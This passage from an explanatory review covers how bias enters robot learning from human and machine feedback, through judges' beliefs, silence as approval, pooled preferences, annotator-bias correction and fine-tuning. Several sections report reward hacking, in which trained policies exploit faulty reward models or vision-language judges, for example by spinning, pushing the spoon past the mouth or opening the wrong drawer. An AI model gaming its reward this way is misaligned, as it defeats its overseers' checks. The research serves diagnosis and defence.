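In a simulated grid with two cliff squares, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated judge believed it did. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates of random movement. When half the moves were random, for example, the average return was −7.36 with a judge who knew this and −8.45 with one who expected no random moves. When 10% were random, the judge who expected none did better, with an average return of 3.11 against 1.47 for the judge with accurate beliefs.

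They then tested whether beliefs affect real people's labels. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, and all the drives were legal. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen the crash video favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small: if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The study measured only the labels, not whether the shift made a trained car drive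 worse.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about the robot's known limits and, when feedback collection alternates with training, regularly showing them what the latest policy does. This seems easy enough to be worth doing, although the evidence for it is modest. A company that prepares its judges with a promotional video instead gives them all the same mistaken belief about what the robot can do.

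### Silence is not approval

People who supervise a working robot give feedback only when they step in. Training methods often treat the rest of the robot's behaviour as approved, which assumes that people step in exactly when they should.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 60 people and a real robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. For half the participants, the arm was on course to succeed in 25% of trials, and for the other half in 75%. The arm followed a fixed script, but participants believed it was learning from them.

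People interfered too little with the bad robot, although the researchers had expected them to distrust it and interfere too much. They failed to step in 11% of the time when the bad robot was about to fail, compared with 3% for the good robot. They made unnecessary corrections in 2% of the bad robot's successful trials and 10% of the good robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the bad one the benefit of the doubt.

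They also conclude that silence is a less reliable sign of success with the good robot, because failures made up 7.1% of its uncorrected trials and 4.1% of the bad robot's. These figures are hard to reconcile with their other results. The bad robot was heading for failure in 75% of trials, and people did not correct 11% of those. Failures should therefore make up about 26% of its uncorrected trials, against about 1% for the good robot. On this calculation, silence is least reliable when the robot is bad, as it often is early in training.

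Bıyık describes a method that tries to interpret silence properly. It assumes that people step in when their own action would be enough of an improvement to justify the effort. In simplified form,

probability of stepping in = Φ(gain − cost)

where Φ turns a number into a probability (0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84%). The gain is how much better the person's action would be than what they expect the robot to do.

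The cost term could introduce a social bias. Suppose two people see the same bad handover coming, and each would gain 1.5 by stepping in. The first has an effort cost of 1 and steps in 69% of the time. The second has painful joints, which raise the cost to 2.5, and steps in only 16% of the time. A method that assumed equal costs would conclude that the second person was happier with the robot, and would learn less from that person even though they needed the change more.

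Learning from takeovers also requires a rule for deciding which of the robot's steps were mistakes. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a VLA with software that marks the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable. If the person took over needlessly, the software marks good steps as undesirable. If the person waited too long, the mistake may have come before those ten steps and received the same label as good behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that people usually waited longer before correcting the less competent robot, so a fixed window could capture one policy's errors but miss another's.

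### Generous ratings and the order of clips

Ratings are biased because people tend to be kind. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) asked 14 people to press one key for good and another for bad while watching recordings of a real robot moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed failures. People still gave on average 1.7 positive marks for each negative one when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 when it had a cute one. The difference between the faces could be chance (p = 0.061). The overall surplus of praise is less surprising given that a failed attempt can contain many good moments. But Eggers and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which 17% of people kept praising a program that was playing Tetris very badly.

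Generous marking does harm when training adds up the marks, because the robot can earn more by never finishing the task. If "good" counts as +1 and "bad" as −1, and people press "good" twice as often as "bad", the average mark is worth +1/3. At that rate, a handover that lasts long enough for 9 marks earns 3 points, and a slower one that gets 30 marks earns 10.

Eggers and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly turning some positive marks into negative ones when a person seemed too generous. This helped in a small simulated game, but their software detected generosity by checking the marks against the game's true reward, and a team that had the true reward wouldn't need the marks.

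Comparisons avoid this particular problem. If a judge adds the same amount to the score of every moment in two equally long clips, the additions cancel out because only the difference between the clips' total scores matters.

The order in which judges see two clips can bias their comparison. Suppose that, on the Bradley-Terry scale, being shown first makes a clip seem better by 1, and the new policy is actually better by 1. If the new policy always comes second, the two effects cancel and judges split evenly. If the order is random, the new policy wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.80. Random order therefore preserves the direction of the difference but somewhat understates its size. Dandekar and colleagues shuffled their clips for this reason, and *TrustRoboReward* (2026) takes similar precautions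 when a model does the comparing.

### Preferences that people make up on the spot

Some answers don't reflect a settled preference. Few people, for example, have considered how close a robot should pass behind their chair. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters often construct a preference as they answer, using whatever the wording or context brings to mind. Sometimes they have no preference and answer to be cooperative.

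In ratings of language-model outputs, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency were only noise, removing it shouldn't shift the average that much in one direction. The result doesn't establish which verdicts were right, and the remaining annotators could differ from those removed in more than consistency.

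A robot team can check whether judgments are consistent by showing some pairs of behaviours twice, days apart, and by asking the same question in different words. But repeating a question can't detect when judges consistently interpret it differently. One judge may take "the better handover" to mean the gentler one and another the quicker one, and both will give the same answers a week later. A more specific question, such as "Which robot made it easier to take the mug?" instead of "Which is better?", helps by leaving less room for interpretation.

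Asking people to explain their judgments may also help. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), people compared videos of two policies without knowing which was which, and had to explain each choice in writing. The paper reports that requiring an explanation made the labels more accurate.

### Pooling people who want different things

Judges can also disagree because they want different things, and each can be right about their own case. Imagine that a team asks people whether the handover robot should pass close to them, which is quicker, or keep a wide distance. Among the judges, 80% prefer close passing and choose it nine times in ten. The other 20% prefer wide passing and choose that nine times in ten. If the team pools all the labels, the share for close passing is

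0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A reward model fitted to these labels scores close passing higher than wide passing by ln(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05, for everyone. Separate models would score close passing 2.20 higher for the majority and wide passing 2.20 higher for the minority. The pooled figure is less than half the majority's and has the wrong sign for the minority. It is also lower than the average preference across everyone, which would be 1.32.

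A policy trained to maximise this reward would pass close to everybody, not just to 80% of people. The 95% confidence interval for the reward difference runs from about 0.60 to 1.49 with 100 labels, and from about 1.00 to 1.09 with 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate more precise, but it is still wrong for one person in five.

If the minority simply likes more space, this is an ordinary task bias. If most of them walk with a stick and could lose their balance, the robot has a social bias, even though no judge was prejudiced and the pool of judges matched the population exactly.

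The labels also reveal little about how much the outcome matters to each person. Someone who finds wide passing slightly tedious and someone who is afraid of falling may each answer consistently nine times in ten, and the formula then gives their preferences equal strength. Bıyık's interface, which lets people rate how much better one behaviour is, could reveal some of the difference, but two people may use the same scale differently.

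A broader panel helps a great deal if the original panel had no one with a walking stick. But a panel split evenly between the two preferences would give a pooled share of 50% and a difference of 0. The robot would then have no basis for choosing between the two distances, even with someone whose wishes were obvious.

Telling people apart starts with recording who gave each label. If each person gives a single anonymous answer, nobody can distinguish this divided pool from a uniform one in which everyone picks close passing 74% of the time. Asking each person the same question twice reveals the difference, because the two answers match 82% of the time in the divided pool and only 62% of the time in the uniform one.

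If a team records which user gave each judgment, it can fit several reward functions and work out which one suits each user. Bıyık describes such a mixture for rankings, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups users by a small number of yes-or-no judgments. Some of that paper's robustness tests flip simulated users' labels at random. These tests check for robustness to noise, but a method could pass them and still learn a mistake that all its users share.

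### Modelling each annotator's bias

Separate reward functions make sense when people legitimately want different things. If something irrelevant is influencing the judges, the team wants to remove its effect instead.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, do this for language models. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The team names an attribute that shouldn't matter, and each annotator gets a number for how strongly they favour it:

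perceived reward = true reward + θ × attribute

Here θ is the annotator's bias, and the attribute is 1 if the response has it and 0 if not. For robots, the attribute could be fast movement. When an annotator who favours speed prefers a fast handover, that choice affects training less, because the bias explains part of it, than when the same annotator prefers a slow one.

One test of BA-DPO used 60 simulated annotators who favoured responses signed with certain names. Before training, the models signed with a woman's name about half the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to about 96%. BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift across two models and two kinds of name. With real annotators who favoured long answers, BA-DPO removed about half of the added length.

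A method that gave more weight to poorly served groups of annotators removed only 4% to 18% of the shift towards the favoured names. Reweighting addresses disagreement between groups, and here the groups largely shared the bias. Similarly, a more diverse panel of people judging robots would do little to correct a bias towards speed if every group were impressed by it.

BA-DPO corrects bias only for the attributes that someone names. When Ferrara and colleagues named one of two biased attributes, the policy remained biased on the other, and the bias on the named one was only partly corrected. A robotics team would have to identify every attribute that might sway its judges, such as speed, smoothness or camera angle, and be able to measure each one.

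### Why labels can't reveal a shared bias

Even for a named attribute, the labels leave one thing undetermined. Take two handovers that differ only in speed. One judge picks the fast one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1, and another picks it 88% of the time, a difference of 2. Many explanations fit these labels perfectly:

| What speed is truly worth | First judge's bias | Second judge's bias |
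|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 |

In every row, worth and bias add up to 1 for the first judge and 2 for the second. The second judge's bias towards speed is always 1 higher than the first's, so the labels determine how the judges differ. They don't determine whether both judges overvalue speed or speed is really worth something. Ferrara and colleagues prove more generally that adding any amount to the attribute's true value and subtracting it from every annotator's bias leaves the probability of every label unchanged.

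Collecting more labels doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, because each predicts all the labels equally well. Adding judges doesn't help either, since each one adds another unknown bias. In the extreme case of the 2017 gripper, every judge had the same blind spot, so their agreement was not evidence that their judgments were correct.

Any method that removes a shared bias must therefore use something other than the labels to determine the right behaviour. By default, BA-DPO uses the model from before preference training and keeps the attribute about as common as it was in that model's outputs. A robot would keep roughly the speed it learned from demonstrations, so if the operators were in a hurry, it would still rush. The team can instead set a target, such as a maximum speed near people, but it must then decide for itself what is right.

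Other methods rely on assumptions about how people err. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), also on language models, includes a model of cognitive bias in training and adjusts how much weight the labels for each question receive. Although three of every four training responses were biased, the method reached 67.6% accuracy on one test set, compared with about 1.7% for the baselines, and 49.2% on another, compared with roughly 9% to 10%. A majority vote could not have achieved this, because most of the responses were biased. The method depends on its model of bias being right, and people judging robots may err in other ways.

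Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the bias that judges share from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. For a robot that hands people mugs of tea, physical measurements could help with this estimate. Sensors can record how hard the mug pressed into the hand and how much tea spilled, and recipients can say whether they felt rushed or startled. If judges prefer fast handovers that spill more tea and startle more people, the team has evidence that the judges overvalue speed. Someone still has to decide how much extra waiting is acceptable to prevent a spill.

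## Fitting a reward model and training against it

A policy can be bad even when the labels are perfect, because the reward model fitted to them only approximates what the judges wanted. Most of the resulting errors are task biases, in which the robot pursues something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the labelled clips. These errors become social biases when the clips show few people from some group, because the reward model then has little data for scoring a handover to someone in that group.

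### How an accurate reward model can mislead

Engineers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which are labelled pairs of attempts that they kept out of its training data. Suppose a model agrees with the judges on 96% of them. Suppose also that 2% of the clips show the robot pressing the mug against the person's chest, and that the model wrongly scores this above everything else. (The handover figures in this section are invented again.)

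About 4% of randomly chosen pairs include such a clip, so the model can get all of those pairs wrong and still reach 96% accuracy. But reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest score, and here, that is pressing the mug against the chest. A fault that affects 4% of test pairs could end up in almost every handover.

The test is even less informative about behaviour that no clip shows. Early in training, the policy behaves much as the robot does in the clips, and the scores are roughly right. Each round of training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, which gradually leads the policy to behaviour that no judge has compared. The labels don't constrain the scores for this behaviour, so some will be too high, and training tends to favour the behaviour that receives them because it selects for high scores.

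*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies this gap mathematically. It shows that, for a given set of data, a low enough test error guarantees low regret, meaning the policy's true reward is close to the best possible. But it also shows that no fixed error level is low enough in every case, so a team can't adopt "96% accuracy" as a general standard.

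### Three simulated tasks with perfect labels

Tien and colleagues ran the first systematic study of the problem in 2022. They used three simulated tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, and recorded 324 attempts of varying quality. Comparing every attempt with every other gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs. The true reward, rather than a person, determined which attempt in each pair was better, so the labels had none of the biases that affect human judgments.

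They fitted a small neural network to these labels and trained a policy on its scores for a million steps. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Unsuccessful reinforcement learning could also explain the low success rates, so Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward. In the feeding task, the bad policy averaged 277 points and the good one 124, although their true rewards were −27 and 129. Training had therefore succeeded in finding behaviour that the reward model scored highly. They call this failure reward misidentification.

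The feeding model had learned to reward how far forward the spoon was instead of how close it was to the mouth. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth in any direction, but most recorded attempts approached from the front. The spoon's position can be written as −10 when it is 10 cm short of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and +10 when it is 10 cm beyond it. A reward equal to this position ranks every approach from the front correctly, but it keeps rising past the mouth, so a spoon behind the person's head scores higher than one at the mouth.

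In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model correctly scored an attempt with a folded arm below a successful reach. But fast rotation was associated with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, and the policy learned to spin the robot faster than in any recording.

More comparisons of the same kind raised success in the feeding task from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with all 52,326. In the scratching task, success never rose much above 1%.

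### What made the errors worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the labels and the size of the network. Removing distractor features, which are inputs that don't affect the true reward, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. These features included the joint speeds, and without them the reward model couldn't reward spinning directly. Removing distractors didn't help on the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

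Noisy labels also did more harm than test accuracy indicated. One simulated judge chose more randomly when two attempts were close in quality, and mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. These random errors led to a systematic error in the policy, which performed far worse than with perfect labels even though test accuracy was at least as high. Adding more of these noisy comparisons seemed to make the policy even worse.

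A larger reward model wasn't reliably better either. The researchers measured the distance between learned and true rewards on a scale where 0 means equivalence. A larger network came closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the labelled attempts (0.210 against 0.233), but was further away on the behaviour that the policies reached in training (0.707 against 0.598).

Hidden causes did the most damage in the feeding task. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4% of the time. When the reward model could observe the food, the robot succeeded 97% of the time in this comparison, compared with 60% in the main experiment. The policy didn't need to observe the food, since one trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information.

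The scratching task failed even with perfect labels, no distractors and no hidden information. Success depends on a combination of contact, movement and limited force, and performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

The study shows that correct labels and high test accuracy are not enough to ensure a correct learned reward, but it can't show how often real systems fail this way, because the researchers chose tasks that exhibit the problem. In a simulated running task whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right after training on 7,140 comparisons. Code supplied all the labels, so the study didn't test how real people's mistakes would interact with these errors. The reward models were tiny networks that received lists of numbers. Today's have billions of parameters and take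 video as input, and pretraining could remove some shortcuts and introduce others.

### Machine judges of robot video

Many current reward models replace the human judge with a machine, usually a vision-language model, that scores the robot's behavior. Some of these machine judges supply preference labels instead of scores, and engineers use those labels as they would human ones. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) warns that hallucinated labels and the errors of a reward model fitted to them can compound, and therefore uses no reward model.

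Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 examples from real robots, scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Their own model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. They then trained a real robot arm on different rewards and tested each policy 20 times per task.

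| Reward used in training | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgment of success | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model produced the better policy. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues also found a strong correlation (r = 0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of the policy trained on it. This seems to contradict Tien and colleagues because Lee and colleagues' reward models ranged from an off-the-shelf model to fully trained ones, while those in the 2022 study were all accurate already. Test accuracy can rule out a poor reward model, but it is much weaker evidence that a high-scoring one is safe to train against.

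Newer judges are good at picking the best of several finished attempts. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots carrying out 52 tasks. The best judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the most complete attempt the highest final score at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice.

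The same judges are bad at detecting when a robot suffers a setback, such as dropping an object. Liang and colleagues marked each moment when the true state of the task improved or worsened, and checked whether the scores moved in the same direction.

| Judge | Setbacks noticed | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two images | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole sequence | 24% | 74% |
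| Claude Opus 5.5, shown two images | 33% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown the whole sequence | 24% | 70% |
| Robometer-4B | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 4% | 21% |

Putting an object in the wrong place was an especially hard error to detect. General-purpose models detected drops fairly well, but were barely more likely to report a setback after a wrong placement than at any other time. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like success to any judge that doesn't check it against the instruction.

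None of the tested judges could indicate that the camera had missed the moment that decided whether the task succeeded. When the video showed none of the task, most of the judges that compared two images still gave a verdict of progress. A judge like this could easily rate the 2017 gripper as a success, even though it only appeared to grasp its object.

A common test of machine judges does not detect these faults because it measures only how closely the scores follow the order of the frames in successful videos. Liang and colleagues point out that a program that ignores the video and reports elapsed time gets a perfect 1.000, higher than any real judge. RoboReward-4B did well on this test, at 0.807, but missed 96% of setbacks.

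Human judges also care about how the robot does the job. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares three reward models with people's rankings of real robot attempts. For picking up and placing objects, the models' rankings matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs. For using tools, they matched on 52% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising.

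Tian, Wu and Bajcsy blame the training data, which consist mostly of successes because laboratories tend to discard failures. Showing one of the models videos of real failures as examples improved its agreement with people. *D&A* (2026) uses a simpler fix that changes only the prompt. The model must describe what happened and define success before it gives a score, which makes it less likely to score a failed attempt as progress.

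### When success and failure rise together

The obvious sign of trouble is a learned reward that rises while the robot gets no better. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task with rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task because the vision-language model often predicted success too early.

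A team that tracks real success would catch that but miss a failure that *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports. A simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers when the upper one was already partly open. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. RoboReward-8B caused the same problem as Robometer.

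The effect carried over to a real arm, which Luo and colleagues tested 120 times in each condition.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained against Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer's overall accuracy gave little indication of how poorly it recognises some failures. Given one successful and one failed attempt picked at random, Robometer scores the success higher about 85% of the time. Most failures are easy to recognise because the robot achieves very little. When the failure is opening the wrong drawer, the figure drops to 54%, barely better than chance.

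Training amplified the wrong-drawer failures even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting policy has a known ideal solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Behaviour therefore becomes more common if it scores well above the average of what it replaces, even if something else scores higher still. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32.

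The starting policy succeeded 17% of the time, opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time and failed in other ways 69% of the time. Those other failures must have had an average score of about 0.18. As a rough calculation, if every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, the formula would raise success to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%, and reduce other failures to 47%.

This explanation also gives the team a check to run before training. They record a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, label the wrong-object failures, and see whether these score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. Luo and colleagues report that the check was right in all nine of their studies, with seven of the predictions made before training. In one block-stacking set-up, it predicted a problem, and training raised the share of wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69%. Wrong-block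 stacks disappeared in two other set-ups where it had predicted no problem. The nine studies cover only two simulated tasks, and the check can only find failures that someone has thought to label.

Stronger optimisation can lower the success rate. If wrong-object attempts get the highest scores, training eventually replaces successes with them. This is the classic form of over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true reward declines. Luo and colleagues saw it in two of their training runs.

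### Correcting a machine judge with a few human labels

Human labels cost much more than machine labels, so a team might collect a few hundred human labels and many thousands of machine labels. Mixing them barely reduces the machine's bias. If a machine judge picks the faster of two handovers in 70% of 10,000 pairs, and people pick it in 58% of another 200, the combined figure is 69.8%.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the machine's error instead. The machine judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled, and the difference becomes a correction:

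corrected figure = machine's average on the large set − average of (machine − human) on the small set

If the machine prefers the faster handover in 72% of the 200 shared pairs, it overstates the preference by 14 points, and the corrected figure is 70 − 14 = 56%. The precision depends on how often the machine and the people disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the shared pairs, the standard error is about 3.0 points, not much better than the 3.5 points from the 200 human labels alone. If they disagree on only 6%, it falls below 2 points. A better judge therefore gives a more precise estimate from the same human labels, but even a poor one doesn't bias the result.

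Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the training objective of DPO, which BA-DPO builds on. In tests on writing with a given sentiment, summarising and dialogue, their methods came close to the results of training on clean labels throughout. They didn't test the methods on robots.

The correction can fail because it treats the human labels as the truth, so it doesn't remove biases that people share with the machine. It also needs the small set to cover the same kinds of behaviour as the large one. If a behaviour is twice as common in the large set as in the small one, the method doubles its weight in the correction. But if the human-labelled pairs include no handovers to seated people, no weighting can reveal how the machine misjudges those handovers.

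Those weights are also harder to use for robots, because an attempt can involve many actions and its weight is the product of one ratio per action. If the new policy is just 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and that single attempt can dominate the correction. Weights become similarly extreme as training moves the policy away from the behaviour that people labelled, so the correction becomes unreliable when the team needs it most.

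### What each remedy assumes

**Fresh labels on the policy's own behaviour.** If training takes the policy beyond the labelled clips, developers can label its new behaviour and refit the reward model. This assumes that judges can recognise the new fault and that the new labels are enough to change the scores. In a preliminary test with perfect labels, Tien and colleagues repeated this cycle 50 times, adding ten attempts by the latest policy each time. The policy still did badly, even though the reward model's test error stayed very low.

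In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that a reward model that had worked for the policy trained alongside it could fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. A team that reuses a reward model for its next robot should therefore test it again.

Choosing comparisons carefully can make each label more useful. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds with a misleading clue. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves, so still water in the recordings usually means the agent has reached the goal. A reward model can learn to reward still water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere. Their method selects for comparison the attempts that would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. In a world with lava,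 it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. The evidence is fairly weak because the experiments used only five runs per method and little label noise. The method is also limited to attempts already recorded.

**Reward regularization** adds a term to the reward model's objective besides the one for fitting the labels. Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue in *REBEL* that the reward model should account for which policy produced the attempts being compared. They add a term, weighted by λ, for the total reward that the current policy would earn under the new reward model.

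The explanation of this term in *REBEL* contradicts the equations. In the equations, the term penalises a reward model that gives the current policy a high total, which would make the model more conservative in scoring whatever the policy has found. *REBEL* describes the term as favouring a high total, which could entrench a mistake. The method beat two alternatives on simulated walking and running, with simulated judges and three runs each. That is a mild test, since a running task was also the exception in which Tien and colleagues' reward model turned out roughly right. The experiments show faster learning, but they don't test whether the method prevents a robot from exploiting a faulty reward.

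Removing irrelevant inputs only works if someone knows which inputs are irrelevant and can separate them from the rest. That was easy in the reaching task, where joint speed was its own number, but the irrelevant details in a camera image are not separate inputs that can be deleted.

Luo and colleagues found an equivalent for images. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the frames again and gave them to Robometer. In the new frames, a robot that had opened the wrong drawer seemed to have done nothing. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the right drawer in 18.3% of trials and failed by opening the wrong one in 10.8%, about the same as policies trained on true completion.

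The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset objects one at a time. It also assumes that what happens to the other objects doesn't matter. If the handover robot knocks over a glass while reaching for the mug, the new frames show the glass standing upright, so the reward model can't penalise the accident. A team using this method would have to score such damage separately.

**Limits on optimisation.** A penalty for moving away from familiar behaviour relies on that behaviour being good enough and on errors appearing only far from it. Neither condition held in the drawer task, where the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training only slowed the increase. Fluri and colleagues prove that a reward model with low test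 error can still lead to a bad policy, even under the kind of penalty used in RLHF.

Training can also exploit errors in the penalty. Tien and colleagues used a second network to estimate how far the policy had strayed from the labelled attempts, and subtracted this estimate from the reward. The policy learned to exploit the second network's errors too, and the results got worse.

A stricter limit is to use the reward model only to choose among finished attempts or filter data. Liang and colleagues argue that the accuracy a reward model needs grows with the optimisation pressure on it. Choosing the best of a few handovers requires only that the scores rank them correctly, which the strongest judges often manage. Guiding every step of training requires a judge that lowers the score when the robot drops the mug or hands over the wrong one, and none of the 27 judges they tested does this reliably.

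## Why repairing one stage may not remove the bias

A team that finds a bias will probably repair whichever stage is easiest to change, for example by replacing the backbone, recording more demonstrations or collecting new preference labels. These repairs can fail because another stage still contains the bias or because they change only the behaviour that someone tested. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and language models rather than robots. It covers both social bias and task bias, which persist for the same reasons.

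### A model with two weights

Suppose one small part of the handover robot's network scores whether there is a mug to pick up. (This example is invented, like the other handover figures in this section.) Its input m is 1 if a mug is on the table, and p is 1 if a person is in view:

score = a × m + b × p

The correct output is m, so the ideal weights are a = 1 and b = 0. But web photographs of mugs often show someone holding one, and pretraining has left a = 0 and b = 1, so the network detects mugs based on whether a person is present.

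During fine-tuning, each example changes each weight by

step size × (right answer − score) × input

If the team records all its pick-up demonstrations with nobody in view, p is always 0, so b stays at 1. Training raises a to 1, and the model scores every recording correctly. But when a person sits down at an empty table, the score is 1, so the robot reaches for a mug that isn't there. More recordings of the same kind would not change b.

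Recordings with people in them can correct this. When a person is in view and there is no mug, the score is 1 and the right answer is 0, so a step size of 0.1 lowers b to 0.9. The speed of the correction depends on how often the two inputs disagree. If half the recordings show a mug, half show a person, and each update averages over all of them, then after t updates

b = (1 − 0.05 × D)ᵗ

where D is the share of recordings that show a mug or a person but not both.

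| Recordings where mug and person disagree | b after 100 updates | b after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, people appear exactly when mugs do. The pretrained weights already fit such data perfectly, so fine-tuning has nothing to correct.

A frozen backbone can also prevent later layers from removing the bias. Suppose it passes on only the sum m + p, where m is 1 if a mug is present and p is 1 if a person is present. A mug alone and a person alone both reach the later layers as 1, so those layers can't distinguish them. With balanced data, the best they can do is score both 0.5. If the frozen backbone passed on m and p separately, a later layer could still learn to ignore the person.

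### When fine-tuning corrects an inherited bias

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) starts from a larger version of this case, with more inputs than training examples. Fine-tuning then leaves the pretrained weights unchanged in every direction that the new data don't cover.

Researchers tested whether a bias learned in pretraining survives fine-tuning. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and pretrained classifiers on the altered collection. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on other tasks whose pictures contained no squares. Adding a square to test pictures still made the classifiers get some wrong that they had otherwise got right. The effect was stronger when the researchers retrained only the last layer than when they retrained the whole network.

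Spreading squares evenly across the classes in the fine-tuning data removed the bias when all layers could change, but not when the earlier layers were frozen. The number of squares in the pretraining data had no clear relation to how much bias survived. Removing most of the misleading pictures from a web dataset might therefore do little to reduce bias.

The same thing happened with more natural features. Salman and colleagues pretrained a classifier on pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then fine-tuned it on pictures without people. The classifier remained highly sensitive to people, even when all layers were trainable. Another classifier learned to associate men with old faces. Fine-tuning it only on women's faces, half young and half old, didn't remove that association. Adding equal numbers of men didn't remove it either when the earlier layers were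 frozen.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, report more encouraging results from retraining every layer. To create a strongly biased starting point, they pretrained a network to classify faces by gender, then fine-tuned it on 1,024 faces to detect another attribute, such as earrings. It ended up no more biased than networks with a more neutral start on seven of eleven attributes, but more biased on the other four.

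The inherited bias mattered most when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender and harder to see than gender. More data reduced this bias. The starting point stopped mattering after about 512 faces for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Small changes to the mix of faces also helped. In one dataset, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the false detection rates for women and men differed by 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without lowering overall performance, while raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points but slightly lowered it. When Wang and Russakovsky reweighted the existing faces instead of adding new ones, the gap fell from 45 points to 34 and then 17.

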